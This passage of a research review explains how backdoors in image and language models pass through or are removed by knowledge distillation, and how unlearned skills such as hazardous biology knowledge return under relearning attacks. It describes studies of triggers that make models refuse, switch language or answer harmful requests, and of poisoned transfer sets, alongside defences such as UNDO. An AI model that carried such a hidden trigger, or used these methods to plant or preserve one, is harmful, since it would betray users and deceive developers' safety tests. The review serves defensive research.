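With one trigger, the network cleaned by attention distillation would pass the common test of an attack success rate below 10%. Repeating the trigger showed that its weights still held a usable backdoor, latent in the same sense as the student's ability to recognise a 3. Yan and colleagues call such incomplete removal useless in practice. That is too strong if an attacker can place only one small patch, but the single-trigger test couldn't distinguish a removed backdoor from a weakened one. Yan and colleagues didn't try repeated triggers on Pang and colleagues' method.

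### Backdoors designed to survive distillation

Cleaning may work against ordinary backdoors partly because their designers weren't trying to defeat it. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who simulates the student in advance so that the teacher's backdoor will survive distillation. Students with several architectures acquired the backdoor, with average attack success rates of 95.92% on MNIST, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on GTSRB. The attack in *INK* also survived distillation, and was sometimes more successful on the student than on the teacher. According to the paper, the backdoored teacher mislabels part of the transfer set during distillation. If so, the teacher's outputs on apparently ordinary images do contain examples of the backdoor, contrary to what Pang and colleagues assumed.

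The risk also depends on which of the teacher's signals the student matches. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, uploaded a backdoored network to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and downloaded it from another account. They trained a smaller student to match its intermediate activations, and the student acquired the backdoor. Attention distillation wouldn't directly give them a small, clean model, because its result is as large as the original network. Their method compresses and cleans at the same time, by reducing the unusually high variance they found in the activations of backdoored networks. They report that it reduced attack success by 85% on average.

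*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that is dormant in the teacher but becomes active in a student distilled on clean images. The teacher classifies even triggered images correctly, so it can pass a backdoor scan. The researchers report that the attack works with several architectures and distillation methods, and they recommend testing every student for backdoors, even if its teacher has passed a security check.

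These attacks require an attacker who controls the teacher's training and expects the teacher to be distilled. They don't invalidate the results against ordinary backdoors, but they limit the argument about clean images. A transfer set without triggers contains no direct examples of the backdoor, but an attacker can train the teacher so that a student learns the backdoor by imitating the teacher's normal behaviour.

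### A clean teacher and a poisoned transfer set

A student can acquire a backdoor even if its teacher has none. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, studied an attacker who can only contribute images to the transfer set. They used a clean teacher and students that started from random weights.

The first experiments used ordinary poisoned images, with a trigger and a false label. A CIFAR-10 student trained only on the labels learned the backdoor almost perfectly. Training only on the teacher's soft targets instead kept the attack success rate close to zero, because the clean teacher classified the images correctly despite the trigger.

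This protection fails if the teacher misclassifies the poisoned images too. Ma and colleagues used images that the clean teacher already assigned to the attacker's class, although people would not. The student then learned to associate the trigger with that class. With labels and soft targets weighted equally, the attack success rate was above 90% for six of the eleven variants they tested on CIFAR-10, compared with 4% after distillation on clean images. Other variants were much less successful, and the weakest reached 13%. Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed near that of a normally distilled student, so measuring it would not reveal the attack. The tests used only one pair of classes for each dataset.

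On ten ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was at least 90%. Students distilled on clean images classified between 7% and 39% of Chihuahuas with the trigger patch as Egyptian cats, the target class. A network without a backdoor would also make some of these mistakes, so an attack success rate should be compared with the rate for such a network on the same classes.

Ma and colleagues suggest checking where transfer images come from and rejecting any image if small alterations to it change the teacher's prediction. They did not test these defences, and stricter filtering could also remove difficult but useful images.

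## Backdoors in distilled language models

A backdoor can make a language model refuse an ordinary request, answer a harmful one or switch to another language when the trigger appears. When distillation is used to remove a backdoor from a language model, it can matter a lot whether the student matches all of the teacher's probabilities or only its top prediction, though this choice usually made little difference for image classifiers.

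### Refusals that pass through probabilities but not through text

Mansurov and colleagues trained their teacher models to answer any request containing a trigger with a fixed refusal sentence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B on about 1,000 requests, half of which contained the trigger and were paired with the refusal. They did this separately for four triggers: a rare word, two arbitrary numbers, and one of a type that earlier researchers had designed to survive distillation. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with the trigger and 2% to 5.5% of those without it.

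Each teacher had two students, one of its own size and a smaller one from the same family. All the students started from weights without the backdoor. The transfer set consisted of either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, or 3,000 prompts to continue a list of numbers. Students trained either on the teacher's text or on its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. No transfer set contained an example of the backdoor. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the students refused triggered requests. Averaged over the four triggers, the refusal rates in per cent were:

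| Student | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-4B | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 30.8 |

The rate across all students and both transfer sets was 1.7% after sequence distillation and 20.5% after logit distillation, compared with 2.2% for the base models. The highest result was 85.5%, for the Gemma-4B student with the trigger designed to survive distillation. The three ordinary triggers also survived, averaging 22% with logit distillation on Dolly.

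The likely reason is that a backdoored teacher behaves almost normally when the trigger is absent, so its text contains almost no evidence of the backdoor. The teacher's probabilities can still differ slightly from those of a clean model. If fine-tuning raised the probability of refusing an ordinary request from 0.1% to 0.3%, 3,000 sampled answers would contain about nine refusals instead of three, which is very little to learn from. A student that matches probabilities gets the raised value on every request, and can also learn which features of a request raise or lower it. The student that recognised a handwritten 3 without training on one learned from the same kind of information.

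The measured refusal rate depends heavily on how refusals are counted. When Mansurov and colleagues counted only responses containing the exact refusal sentence, every student scored 0%, including the one that the judging model scored at 85.5%. The students' refusals used different wording, often a claim not to understand the request. The judging model seems reliable enough. Its judgments matched people's on 98% of 50 sampled responses, and its scores for the teachers were within one percentage point of the exact count.

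Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sampled text did not transmit the backdoor at all, but one of their other measurements leaves some doubt. They calculated each model's probability of producing the teacher's refusal sentence after a triggered request. For Gemma-4B, training on the teacher's Dolly text raised the average log-probability per token from −3.20 to −1.38, or from about 4% to 25% per token. The log-probability also rose for the other three students. The students may have learned the sentence from the teacher's few refusals of clean requests, without any link to the trigger, but one can't tell because there are no matching figures for the students on clean requests.

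### Benchmark knowledge

Mansurov and colleagues used the same four kinds of distillation to test whether a student acquires its teacher's knowledge of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Such knowledge can make a student look more capable than it is, even if a search of its training data finds none of the questions.

The experiments used two multiple-choice benchmarks. For GPQA, which has difficult science questions, the teacher trained on the 448 questions of the main set. These include the 198 "Diamond" questions on which the students were later tested, so any gain would come from the teacher having trained on the test questions. For ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, the teacher trained on one set and the students were tested on another, so a gain would reflect a transferable skill.

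The four students' average GPQA score rose from 26.25% to 29.42% after training on the teacher's number sequences and to 31.06% after training on its Dolly text. Mansurov and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmark knowledge passes even through number sequences, which contain no words.

Their own control weakens that claim. They distilled Qwen3-0.6B from a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark, which left these differences in percentage points between students of the two teachers:

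| Transfer data and signal | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | 1.52 | 8.87 |
| Numbers, probabilities | 1.01 | 3.50 |
| Dolly, text | 5.05 | 8.02 |
| Dolly, probabilities | 4.04 | 7.68 |

On GPQA, 1.52 points is three questions out of 198. The sampling error of a single score near 30% is about 3.3 points, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Each configuration was trained only once, with the same random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. The GPQA result for number sequences is therefore too weak to rely on, and even the Dolly result needs repeating.

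ARC-Challenge provides better evidence because it has far more test questions, and the student of the benchmark-trained teacher outscored the student of the clean teacher in all four cases. With number sequences, they scored 56.31% and 47.44% respectively, compared with 50.00% before distillation. Some of the gain may not reflect knowledge of science, because the teacher had also practised answering with a single letter, the format used to score the students.

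The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4B was already too good to improve much. A simpler explanation, which also covers the smaller Gemma student, is that their teacher had no measurable gain to pass on. It scored 88.57% after its benchmark training, slightly below the 89.42% it scored before.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, provide stronger evidence that a skill can pass through unrelated text. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, after removing anything related to counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, averaged over three runs. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When they trained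 only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

A skill that the student lacked was harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38%. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation. Text may be enough to strengthen a skill that the student partly has, such as answering multiple-choice questions, while a new skill needs the teacher's probabilities.

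The same paper qualifies Mansurov and colleagues' result on backdoors. Its teacher answered in French if a request contained a woman's name. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. It then answered in French for 23.5% of requests with a woman's name, 20.2% of those with women's names that the teacher had not trained on, and 0.0% of those with a man's name. Another version of the experiment transferred the backdoor through sampled text alone, but used 4.5 million sequences, 1,500 times as many as Mansurov and colleagues. Sampled text may therefore carry a backdoor, but very weakly.

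### The exact trigger or something looser

A student that refuses when the trigger is present may have learned something different from what its teacher learned. Some of Mansurov and colleagues' students gave the trigger itself as the reason for refusing. One refused to write a database query containing the trigger word, giving the reason that the word was not valid syntax. Such a student might refuse given any odd word in the same place, but Mansurov and colleagues didn't try other words.

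Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, did. Their trigger was a rare two-letter string, and they compared it with six other two-letter strings. They define selectivity as

S = A − (1/6) Σ_j C_j

where A is the rate at which a model gives the fixed refusal when the trigger is present, and C_j is the rate for control string j. The teachers came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 or 4 billion parameters. The students, from the same families, had 0.5 or 1 billion and started without a backdoor. They trained on the teacher's responses to 3,000 requests, using both the text and the probabilities. Unlike in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, 150 of these requests contained the trigger.

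For one group of models, the trigger was at a random place in the request, and for another it was always at the end. The average refusal rates in per cent, over three teachers per row, were:

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, control strings | Student, trigger | Student, control strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 |
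| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 |

Every student was less selective than its teacher when the trigger was at a random position. The Qwen students mostly failed to learn the backdoor, while the Gemma students learned it but refused more often than their teachers on the wrong strings. When the trigger was at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more precise than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had refused after almost any two-letter ending, which measuring attack success alone would not have shown.

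Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, on the same requests paired with human-written answers or, for the 150 triggered requests, the fixed refusal. With the trigger at the end, these students were nearly as selective as the distilled ones in Llama (0.886 against 0.910) and Gemma (0.771 against 0.805). They had learned the backdoor from the poisoned examples, so a clean teacher would not have protected them. The small Qwen students did need the teacher. Their selectivity was 0.013 without it, 0.398 when trained only on its text, and 0.513 with full distillation. Once the transfer set includes triggered requests, the refusals appear in the text, and the teacher's probabilities add less.

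The position of the trigger in the transfer set also determined where the student's backdoor worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of requests refused 44% to 89% of requests that had it in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of requests with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% of requests with it at the end. A developer who tested such a student only with the trigger in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

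When the transfer set contained no triggered requests, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that existing backdoors do not transfer effectively when a language model learns from a teacher's probabilities on clean data, though it also shows that an attacker can design one that does. Mansurov and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding about existing backdoors, since an ordinary trigger produced refusals in up to 46% of cases.

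Part of the conflict may come from the scoring. Sumit and colleagues counted a response only if it began with the exact refusal, and Mansurov and colleagues' students also scored zero when judged by exact wording. The use of control strings could explain more of the conflict, because a student that refuses after any odd string has a selectivity of zero. The students also differed, as all of Sumit and colleagues' students were smaller than their teachers, and Mansurov and colleagues found that smaller students acquired less of the backdoor. Settling the question would require a test that uses control strings and recognises refusals with different wording.

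### A weakness without a trigger

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, describe their subject as a backdoor, but their teachers had no trigger. They altered the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that the models became less likely to refuse any harmful request. The altered models then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and unaltered copies trained on the text. For an alteration of strength α, the share of the teacher's change that reached the student is

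τ = (S_α − S_0) / (T_α − T_0)

where T and S are the shares of 100 harmful requests that teacher and student answered, and the subscript 0 stands for no alteration. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher answered 92% of the harmful requests and its student 60%, up from 4% and 6%, which gives τ = 0.61. Llama resisted more. A teacher that answered 45% left its student at 5%, and the student rose to 25% only when the teacher reached 94%.

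Sequence distillation thus transmitted a good part of this weakness, though it hardly transmitted Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor. The difference fits their explanation, since a backdoor affects a teacher's text only when the trigger is present, while a change that is active on every request can affect all of it. However, Konig and colleagues didn't test alterations in random directions, so some of the students' loss of caution could come from training on text from an altered model, regardless of the direction of the alteration.

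### On-policy distillation

One might expect on-policy distillation to keep a backdoor out, because the student writes the responses and a clean student would rarely write the triggered behaviour. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found the opposite. Their main teacher, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. The student was a clean model of the same size, and 2% of the requests in the transfer set contained the trigger. The results, in per cent with the spread between runs, were:

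| Method | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 2.9 |
| Logit distillation | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 2.9 |
| Reverse KL on the teacher's text | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 12.6 |

Sequence and logit distillation give results too similar to distinguish here, unlike in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments. This is probably again because the teacher's text now includes responses to triggered requests, so it contains examples of the backdoor behaviour. The last row uses the same loss as on-policy distillation, so the higher rate in the first row must come from training on text the student wrote.

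Fu and colleagues first checked whether the student was reinforcing its own occasional harmful answers. They removed all such answers before the teacher scored them, but the backdoor still transferred. They then looked at how the trigger changes the teacher's scores. For each possible next token v after the same partial response, let

δ(v) = ln [ p_T(v | with trigger) / p_T(v | without trigger) ]

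The trigger changes the reverse-KL loss at that position by −Σ_v p_S(v) δ(v), up to a constant factor. The student can therefore reduce its loss on triggered requests by giving more probability to tokens that the trigger makes more likely for the teacher, even if it never finishes a harmful answer. When Fu and colleagues averaged the teacher's log-probabilities with and without the trigger and used the average for both triggered and clean requests, the student behaved almost the same on both.

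They turned this into a defence that replaces unusual words in each request with synonyms and has the teacher score the student's response under both versions. Where the teacher's two sets of probabilities differ too much, the student learns from the set for the version with synonyms. This cut harmful answers to triggered requests from 89.2% to 15.0%, while four existing defences left between 30.8% and 55.0%. The method depends on the trigger being an unusual word that has a synonym.

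Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied the use of on-policy distillation to make a student safer. Their Qwen2.5 teachers reliably refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When 3% of the requests used for distillation contained the trigger, a 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size answered about 67% of triggered harmful requests, and a 7-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size answered about 50%. Without the trigger, both students answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, which was less than before distillation, so they would have appeared safer in an ordinary safety test.

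Longer training made the backdoor stronger. With only ten triggered requests among about 1,000, the smaller student showed almost no sign of the backdoor after eight passes through the data, but after sixteen it answered 67% of triggered harmful requests. Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to the teacher's feedback, which directly covers only tokens that the student already gives a fairly high probability. At first, the backdoored teacher gives few of these tokens a high probability. Limiting the size of the teacher's feedback delayed the backdoor further but did not reliably prevent it.

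The two studies had different results for smaller students. Luo and colleagues found almost no transfer from a larger teacher to a smaller student at 1%, even after sixteen passes. Fu and colleagues reported success rates of 31.7% to 71.7% at 0.5%, and in three of their four pairs the student was smaller than the teacher. A percentage may be the wrong measure, since 1% of Luo and colleagues' data was only ten requests. The studies also used different triggers and teachers, so neither figure can serve as a safe limit.

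### A small clean teacher for a large poisoned student

Before most of this work, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, made the poisoned model the student instead of the teacher. Their teacher was BERT, a much smaller and older language model. They assumed it was clean and fine-tuned it on clean, labelled text. The students were LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 models with backdoors in their weights, and the main task was to classify short texts. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones, making it practical for large models.

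The student's loss had three parts: cross-entropy on the correct labels, the KL divergence from the teacher's softened probabilities, and the squared distance between the two models' final internal representations. On film reviews with a rare-word trigger, the attack still succeeded 99.78% of the time on LLaMA3 and Vicuna and 92.85% on Qwen2.5 after LoRA fine-tuning alone. With the small teacher, the rates fell to 2.20%, 6.27% and 7.04% respectively, and accuracy stayed at about 96%.

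Imitating the teacher's probabilities contributed little to this. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately on film reviews with a phrase as the trigger:

| Parts of the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.89% | 90.21% | 83.06% |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 84.27% | 91.20% | 68.54% |
| Labels and internal representations | 5.39% | 5.83% | 32.56% |
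| All three | 9.13% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

Matching the internal representations contributed most to removing the backdoor, as matching attention maps had for image classifiers. A poisoned student and a clean teacher already give much the same answers on clean text, so training on the teacher's probabilities does little to change the parts of the student that respond to the trigger.

The method was less successful when the task was sorting news articles into topics. When the trigger was a sentence structure rather than a word, attacks still succeeded 37.60% of the time on LLaMA3 and 46.80% on Vicuna. Even where the rate fell close to zero, the poisoned weights were still in the model, because LoRA only adds to them. Anyone who removed the added weights would restore the original backdoor.

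## Making unlearning last by distilling into fresh or damaged weights

Zhao and colleagues' cleaned models still contained the poisoned weights, and developers face a similar difficulty when they want to remove a dangerous skill. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose a specified skill or piece of knowledge. Developers usually fine-tune the finished model a little, after which it does badly on the unwanted subject and about as well as before on everything else. But the skill tends to return if someone fine-tunes the model again.

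Łucki and colleagues restored most of an unlearned model's hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Those examples can't have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. Newer methods can have the same weakness. The method in *BLADE* (2026) and a rival method in the same test both lose some of their effect after a single pass of fine-tuning over the forgotten material.

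The problem is most serious for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them. Lee and colleagues report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that an unlearned skill returns much more slowly if the developer first distils the unlearned model into a student that starts with random weights.

### The relearning test

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes a model on the removed material to measure how fast the skill returns. In an unusually demanding version, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens for a language and about 2 million for arithmetic. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. They reported the best result an attacker could have achieved at each point with any of these rates, so a model does well only if it resists relearning at all ten.

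The test needs a baseline, because any model can learn Korean from enough Korean text. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a comparison model, which they call an oracle, with the same design and the same data minus the unwanted part. The oracle shows how fast a model learns the skill for the first time, so an unlearned model that relearns it much faster must have kept something useful. Developers of large models rarely have an oracle, since they would have to find every relevant document in the training data and then retrain from scratch.

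If the fine-tuning data contain the test answers, a high score may only mean that the model has just learned them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on held-out questions. It also notes that gains from fine-tuning are hard to compare between models that start from different accuracies. Lee and colleagues also tested on held-out text and problems, but Korean and multiplication are general skills that a model can learn from scratch during the test, so their results depend on the comparison with the oracle.

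### Two students with the same outputs

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model, a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the skill to remove. They trained the oracle on a billion tokens of English alone.

The oracle then served as the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained on equal parts English and Korean text, minimising the forward KL divergence to match the oracle's next-token probabilities. Since the oracle had never learned Korean, matching it on Korean text meant making equally poor predictions. The divergence approached zero for both students, so they behaved almost exactly like the oracle and like each other.

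Lee and colleagues then gave all three models the relearning test. The student that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's pace.

They repeated the experiment with a model of 300 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of English text and arithmetic. They tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The problems included equations and short stories about marbles or cookies. Again, the student with the original weights relearned quickly and the student with random weights relearned slowly, at every learning rate.

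The student that relearned quickly had a latent capability, meaning that its outputs showed no sign of Korean but its weights were still close to ones that could produce it. A small remaining difference between its outputs and the oracle's probably doesn't explain the fast relearning, because the student that started from random weights also matched the oracle only approximately but relearned slowly.

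Hinton and colleagues describe a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, but this description doesn't capture the difference. Two models can compute nearly the same mapping and still respond very differently to further training, so a developer who tests only their answers can't tell them apart, however many questions the test contains.

In a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee gives his own explanation of why further training can bring back a suppressed skill. A network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many skills. Most unlearning methods change these weights very little, so further training only has to reconnect the skill to them. Lee says that experiments support this view, but that he has no formal argument that it must be true.

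The experiment also suggests a limit on unlearning methods that train only a model's outputs. The oracle is about the best teacher such a method could have, since it never learned the unwanted skill. If a student with the original weights relearns the skill quickly even after matching the oracle, a better teacher probably won't solve the problem.

The student with random weights had about as much Korean in its inputs as the bilingual model, but its targets contained almost no information about which Korean token came next. The omitted-digit student had no 3s in its inputs, but its targets included probabilities for 3, and it still learned to recognise the digit. The targets therefore seem to matter more than the inputs.

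### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who already had an oracle would have no need to clean the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. They produced teachers with three existing unlearning methods:

- Gradient Difference (GradDiff) lowers the loss on text to keep and raises it on text to forget: L = L_retain − L_forget.
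- Maximising Entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to give every token the same probability on text to forget: L = L_retain + L_uniform.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on internal activations. It pushes them in a random direction on text to forget and keeps them close to the original ones on other text: L = L_preserve + L_misdirect.

All three appeared to work well in at least one setting. MaxEnt raised the bilingual model's cross-entropy on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, and on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The Korean score was barely better than the 12.45 or so that a model would get by giving equal probability to each of the Gemma tokeniser's roughly 256,000 tokens. GradDiff raised the cross-entropy to 5.08 on English and 35.13 on Korean. The Korean score was far worse than an even guess because GradDiff's loss function rewards giving the correct token ever lower probabilities.

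Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a student of the same design with random starting weights. They trained the student on the original training text, including the Korean or the multiplication problems, for as many steps as the original model. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities using the forward KL. They call this procedure Unlearn-and-Distill. The developer needs labelled examples only for the unlearning step, whereas data filtering would require a label for every document. In the language setting, the labelled examples made up less than 0.01% of the training data.

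In the relearning test, the students regained Korean and multiplication much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The improvement appeared with all three unlearning methods, so it doesn't seem to depend on any one of them.

In the arithmetic setting, the RMU student resisted relearning better than its teacher but less well than the other students. Before unlearning, the model solved 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. MaxEnt lowered these scores to 80% and 1.3%, and RMU lowered them to 62% and 6.8%. The RMU teacher was therefore worse than the MaxEnt teacher at addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and better at multiplication and division, which it was meant to lose. Lee and colleagues suggest that this explains why its student was less resistant.

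The teacher may have revealed more about multiplication than its accuracy suggests, because it may give the correct answer a raised probability in many of the problems it gets wrong. A student could learn from those probabilities, as in the experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová. Starting the student from random weights keeps it from inheriting what was hidden in the teacher's weights, but doesn't stop it from learning what is still in the teacher's outputs.

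### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Training a student from random weights takes about as much compute as training the original model. Lee and colleagues developed a method that needs less, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer first suppresses the skill with a method such as MaxEnt, then makes a damaged copy of the suppressed model, and finally trains the copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. Pang and colleagues used a similar idea to remove backdoors, but they re-initialised some of the student's weights, whereas UNDO changes all of them a little.

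The damaged weights are

θ_noised = (1 − α) θ_old + α β N

where θ_old are the suppressed model's weights and N is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.2, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The new weight is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212

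Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight to 0.2, and the noise adds only 0.012. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it is completely random.

The student trained until it reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep, or until it had gone once through the original training data. Lee and colleagues measured robustness as

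R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the removed skill after the relearning test. A value of 0 means that the student is no more robust than its teacher, and a value of 1 means that it is as robust as a model trained on filtered data.

More heavily damaged students were more robust but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with the amount of training, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, damage helped little until α reached about 0.55. The strength of the noise, β, mattered much less than α, and values between 0.05 and 0.5 usually worked at least as well as 1.0. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for 0.01% of the training data.

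The saving in computation may be smaller than this, because Lee and colleagues measured it in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By the estimate Busbridge and colleagues use in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a teacher the same size as the student increases the computation per token by a third. If each step processed the same amount of text, distilling for 60% to 80% of the steps would therefore take about 80% to 107% as much computation as retraining. This doesn't affect the saving in labels, which may be more valuable because reliable labels for a whole training set are hard to get.

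With α = 0.6, an UNDO student keeps 40% of each weight, slightly more than the 37.5% at which Stanton and colleagues' image classifier became a nearly perfect copy of its teacher. UNDO's teacher has already stopped showing the unwanted skill, so the developer wants the student to return to the teacher's visible behaviour. But the student may also return to weights from which the skill is easy to relearn. Relearning is slower at higher α, which suggests that this happens less as the damage increases.

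Lee and colleagues compared UNDO at α = 0.6 with other methods after 0, 40 and 500 steps of relearning. GradDiff and MaxEnt did well at first but deteriorated quickly. So did two methods designed to resist relearning: Sharpness-Aware Minimization, which looks for weights whose outputs stay similar when the weights change slightly, and Representation Noising, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. UNDO performed better than the other unlearning methods at every stage and came close to matching data filtering.

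### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B

Korean and multiplication are convenient test skills because Lee and colleagues controlled all the training data and could easily separate what to remove from what to keep. Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from ordinary biology or computing, so they also tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model. They used the biology and cybersecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions.

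The teachers were copies of Gemma that had unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU. The students were copies of these teachers with every weight shrunk by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0). They matched the teachers' probabilities on about 300 million tokens, mostly web pages and Wikipedia articles. The relearning tests covered seven types of attack, with different texts, question formats and lengths. Some attacks shrank the weights by 5% before fine-tuning. Representation Noising withstood several types but was much more vulnerable to attacks that shrank the weights first, so a single relearning test can make a method look safer than it is.

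UNDO made both kinds of unlearning more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity. But Lee and colleagues report that the students' MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, by which they apparently mean percentage points. Other methods balanced safety and general knowledge about as well as UNDO did.

Stronger damage would probably have made the students more robust, but they couldn't recover from it. MMLU accuracy after distillation was:

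| α | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Random guessing among four answers also gives 25%, so nothing measurable was left at the setting that had worked best in the Korean and arithmetic comparison.

Lee and colleagues attribute this problem to too little training. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and they used 300 million, or 0.015% of that. In the earlier experiments, repairing a model with α = 0.6 took about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma, those shares would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. They expect that a large developer with the original data and enough computers would not have this problem.

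That is plausible, but they haven't shown it. The transfer sets also differed. In the earlier experiments, much of the transfer set came from the domain to be removed, so the student was trained directly to imitate the teacher's ignorance. The Gemma transfer set consisted of general text, with no collection of hazardous material. Training on more text of this kind might restore Gemma's general knowledge without improving its resistance as much as in the experiments on Korean and arithmetic.

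The method seems most practical for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning before the distillation adds little computation. But the student has to start from weights that never contained the skill, or from sufficiently damaged ones. Many distilled models don't meet this condition, including the DeepSeek-R1 students, which started as existing Qwen and Llama models.

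### Students that keep the original weights

Distillation is also common in cheaper unlearning methods that leave the student's starting weights undamaged. One early version comes from Chundawat and colleagues, who asked in a 2023 paper whether an incompetent teacher could induce forgetting in image classifiers. The student is a copy of the original network and has two teachers. On examples to keep, it matches the original network, and on examples to forget, it matches a network with random weights. With u equal to 1 for an example to forget and 0 for any other, its loss is

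L = (1 − u) KL(p_original ‖ p_S) + u KL(p_random ‖ p_S)

This teaches the student to give uninformative answers on the chosen examples. Its weights still begin with everything that the original network had learned.

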